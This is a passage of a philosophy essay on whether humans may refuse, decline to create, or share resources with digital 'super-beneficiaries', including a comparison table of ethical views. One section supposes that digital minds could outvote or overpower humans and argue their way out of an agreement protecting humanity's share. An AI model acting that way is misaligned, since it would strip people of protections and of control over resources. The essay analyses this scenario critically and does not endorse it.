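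It may also be too strict about small harms. A city that builds an opera house subjects thousands of people to months of noise, including some who dislike opera. We usually allow this, perhaps because the residents can vote and will benefit from other projects. If the policy took only a hundredth of a unit from each person, an official with proper authority might be allowed to impose it. But each person would lose a tenth of what her life is worth, a harm closer to a broken arm than to months of noise.

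Shiffrin was writing about the decision to have children. Parents impose the burdens of life on a child who couldn't have consented and wouldn't have been harmed by never existing. Shiffrin thinks having children is morally more complicated than giving someone a present, though she doesn't conclude that it is always wrong. If she is right, the makers of a superior being might owe it compensation for any suffering in its life, even if that life is good overall.

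### Killing and replacing everyone

Without some constraint on harming, the equal-weight claim implies something much worse than the policy. Killing the hundred people would remove at most 10,000 units, while creating eleven beings with lives worth 1,000 units each would add 11,000. If we should always produce the greatest total, and new lives count in full, we should kill the people when this is the only way to make room for the beings.

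Simon Knutsson makes this objection in "The World Destruction Argument". Philosophers have long criticised negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, for having to approve of killing everyone painlessly. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians and many other consequentialists would similarly have to approve of killing everyone and replacing them with beings whose lives contained more well-being.

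A traditional utilitarian can say that in practice any such attempt would cause terror and probably fail. That is very likely true, but a negative utilitarian can say the same about destroying the world. The reply also gives the wrong reason for objecting. If someone had a perfectly reliable way of killing us in our sleep and filling the Earth with happier beings, we would still have a strong objection that didn't depend on the risk of a mistake.

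A person-affecting view offers only partial protection. If creating the new beings benefits nobody, their happiness can't justify the killing. But the view doesn't rule out killing the hundred people to give their resources to a super-beneficiary that already exists.

A constraint against killing covers both cases. It needn't be absolute, since many people who accept such constraints think we may kill one person to save a city. But saving a city prevents harm. If Shiffrin is right, we can hold that we may kill a few people to prevent a great catastrophe, and still deny that any amount of extra bliss could justify killing them.

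The equal-weight claim could still be true as a claim about outcomes, since a world of superior beings could be better than ours even if it would be wrong to kill us to bring it about.

Shiller takes a similar position when he rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it. But he also finds the distinction between doing harm and allowing it highly suspect, so the basis for this exclusion is unclear. His principle requires that the sacrifice be comparatively small, which rules out massacres but might not rule out secretly adding a contraceptive to the water supply, if most people minded only a little and the benefits were vast enough. If the right to have human children also means that others may not stop us, it is a better basis for excluding force than the size of the sacrifice. But then he needs some constraints that don't depend on how much good we could do.

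### Declining to create

Agar argued that a simple way to avoid being overwhelmed by the claims of post-persons is not to create them. Shulman and Bostrom note that a similar argument applies to super-beneficiaries. Even if their moral status were the same as ours, they could have the strongest claim to nearly all scarce resources if they gained enough from whatever we gave them.

People often reason like this about their families. A couple with two children may decide against a third because they know how much they would owe her and how little would be left for the others. Hardly anyone thinks this is unfair to the child they decide not to have.

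Shulman and Bostrom note that if our decision about super-beneficiaries also changes which humans are born later, those later humans can't complain that we made them worse off. So a person-affecting version of the argument mainly protects people alive when we choose. On views that regard good new lives as an important value, it fails altogether, because declining to create super-beneficiaries would give up most of the value the future could contain.

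In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen gives a reason to think we may decline even if this is true. He offers counterexamples to the principle that prerogatives and constraints become insignificant by comparison when enough value is at stake. One is Scanlon's case of Jones, whom we may rescue however much enjoyment the viewers would lose. Like limited aggregation, this case supports the people's refusal when the benefit is a vast number of tiny gains, but not when it is one large gain.

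Mogensen's other argument uses a case like Frick's, in which Hiroko can have a blind child now or wait a year and have a different child who can see. He assumes that blindness lowers a person's well-being, though he admits that some philosophers deny it. He thinks it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but that she has no obligation to.

He supports this by changing her options. She could permissibly have the blind child if the only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the only alternative were the sighted child. It would then be surprising if it were wrong for her to have the blind child when she could have the sighted one instead. Mogensen concedes that permissions don't always combine in this way. You may risk your life to save someone instead of keeping a lunch appointment, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not play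 video games instead of keeping the appointment. So he hasn't proved that Hiroko may conceive now, but he has challenged anyone who disagrees to explain why not.

Mogensen adds that if Hiroko may make this choice once, she may presumably make it repeatedly, so there is no limit to the value she may forgo. If he is right, humans are permitted to have human successors however much better the lives of superior successors would be. Unlike Scheffler's permission, this one has no ratio of benefit to sacrifice above which it ceases to apply.

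A choice that is permissible once may not be permissible every time. You may ignore any particular appeal from a charity, but it doesn't follow that you may ignore all of them for your whole life. Perhaps humans may likewise choose human successors many times, but are not entitled to do so for ever regardless of how much value the future would lose. Still, it is much easier to believe that we may decline to create superior beings than that we may refuse to make any sacrifice for those who already exist, because declining to create them leaves nobody in need.

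We could also restrict the creation of such beings without banning it. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Any society would restrict this, for example by making prospective parents post a bond large enough to support their offspring. A similar rule would prevent the makers of digital minds from leaving everyone else to pay for their upkeep. But no bond could meet all the claims of a super-beneficiary that always gained more than humans from an extra unit of resources.

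### Dividing the resources

The conflict may look less severe when we consider everything there is to share. Shulman and Bostrom compare three divisions:

- **A.** Humans get all the resources.
- **B.** Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- **C.** Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

Measured by total well-being, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that C might also be more than 90 per cent as good as A from an ordinary human standpoint, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If the economy grew to a trillion times its present size, a 0.01 per cent share would be a hundred million times what all of humanity has now.

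That 90 per cent depends on how quickly more wealth stops making human lives better. If well-being grows with the logarithm of wealth, each tenfold increase does the same amount of good. Division A gives humans twelve such increases and C gives them eight, so C provides only two-thirds of the possible improvement over today. C would reach 90 per cent only if the economy grew by a factor of 10⁴⁰. But human well-being may level off faster than this. For example, a woman who already has perfect health, a beautiful home and all the time she wants may gain hardly anything from owning another galaxy.

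The comparison also changes if we care how many humans there are. C could support only one ten-thousandth as many people as A, so someone who wanted as many happy humans as possible would find it only one ten-thousandth as good. C still suits those who want humanity to flourish, and perhaps those who love humanity as a particular thing.

A fixed share resembles what Scheffler calls a protected zone. A person would have to do the most good for half of her time and could do whatever she liked in the other half. Scheffler rejects this partly because it would split her into an egoist and a perfect consequentialist. A split between two kinds of being is less troubling, since a species doesn't need a unified personality. But he also objects that nothing would limit what she did in her free half. The same objection applies to division C if humans could use their share to create minds in agony. Shulman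 and Bostrom therefore want any agreement to include measures against producing extreme misery, even if humans end up somewhat worse off.

### When we don't know which view is right

An official who is unsure about population ethics has a further reason to choose division C. Suppose he is 90 per cent confident that only human flourishing matters, and on that view A scores 100, C scores 90 and B scores 0. He gives the remaining 10 per cent to the total view, on which B scores either one million or ten million, C scores 99.99 per cent of that, and A scores roughly nothing. He then multiplies each score by his confidence in the view and adds up the results for each division.

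| Division | If the total view scores B at 1 million | If the total view scores B at 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A: all to humans | 90 | 90 |
| B: all to super-beneficiaries | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| C: 99.99 to 0.01 per cent | 100,071 | 999,981 |

In the first case, he should choose C. In the second, he should give humans nothing, even though he is 90 per cent confident that this is the worst possible result. If we maximise expected moral value in this way, views on which large populations matter enormously can determine our choices even when we think those views are unlikely to be true. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord described this effect in 2017.

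The official could often avoid this by giving humans an even smaller share. He could also question the scores, since it is hard to say what makes a unit on one moral view equal to a unit on another. Or he could reject the method and treat moral views like parties in a parliament, where a party with most of the seats doesn't lose every vote because a small party cares more intensely. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that uncertainty should lead us to set something aside for existing humans than to give everything to super-beneficiaries. That seems right, because an official who ignores the view he finds most convincing isn't being cautious.

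### Would both sides keep to it?

Shulman and Bostrom worry more about whether both sides would keep such an agreement than about how to describe it. While we humans control the resources, we may be tempted to keep more than our share. Once there are many capable digital minds, they could outvote or overpower us. If every mind had an equal vote, the digital minds could change the property rules that protected our 0.01 per cent.

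The digital minds could also have a moral argument for breaking the agreement. Most of them would not have existed when humans made it, and every generation of super-beneficiaries could say that it would gain far more from our share than we do. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans to minorities that societies protect at considerable expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison with the elderly doesn't quite fit, because most people expect to be old one day and no digital mind expects to become a biological human. Few people would find the comparison with rhinos reassuring, but it is closer, because no human expects to become a rhino.

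Another way to protect the agreement is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and will design their successors to want the same. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect their grandparents. But Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that we might object if parents engineered embryos to guarantee that respect. If a being can't help supporting our privileges, its support isn't the same kind of agreement as that of someone who could have refused.

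One proposed test of any arrangement is whether we would accept it for humans in similar circumstances. Restrictions on copying could pass. If people could duplicate themselves just before an election, we would probably make them share one vote with their duplicates. A rule that gave some minds less simply because they ran on silicon would fail.

### What each view permits

The table assumes that the people would lose 1,000 units in total, that they may multiply their losses by 10 where a view includes a prerogative, and that new lives count in full unless the view implies otherwise.

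| View | May the people refuse a transfer to an existing being? | May they decline to create one? | May someone impose the loss on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | only if it gains no more than they lose | only if its life is worth no more than they lose | yes, if the gain is at least as large |
| Prioritarianism, using square roots | up to a gain of about 5,880 in the improvement case | up to a life worth about 2,630 | yes, above those limits |
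| Strong person-affecting view on which existing is never better than not existing | depends on how it weighs gains and losses | yes, however good the life | creating someone gives no reason to |
| Partiality that only breaks ties | only if it gains no more than they lose | the same, though partiality may have more force here | leaves this open |
| Scheffler's prerogative | up to a gain of 10,000 | up to a life worth 10,000 | yes, for the greater good, and sometimes for the taker's own benefit |
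| The same prerogative with a constraint against harming | up to a gain of 10,000 | up to a life worth 10,000 | no, except perhaps to prevent much greater harm |
| Shiffrin's principle | leaves this open | leaves this open | not for a pure benefit |
| Mogensen's view of Hiroko's choice | leaves this open | yes, perhaps however good the life | leaves this open |
| Shiller's view | leaves this open | perhaps, but it would be better to replace ourselves if the cost is low | not by force |
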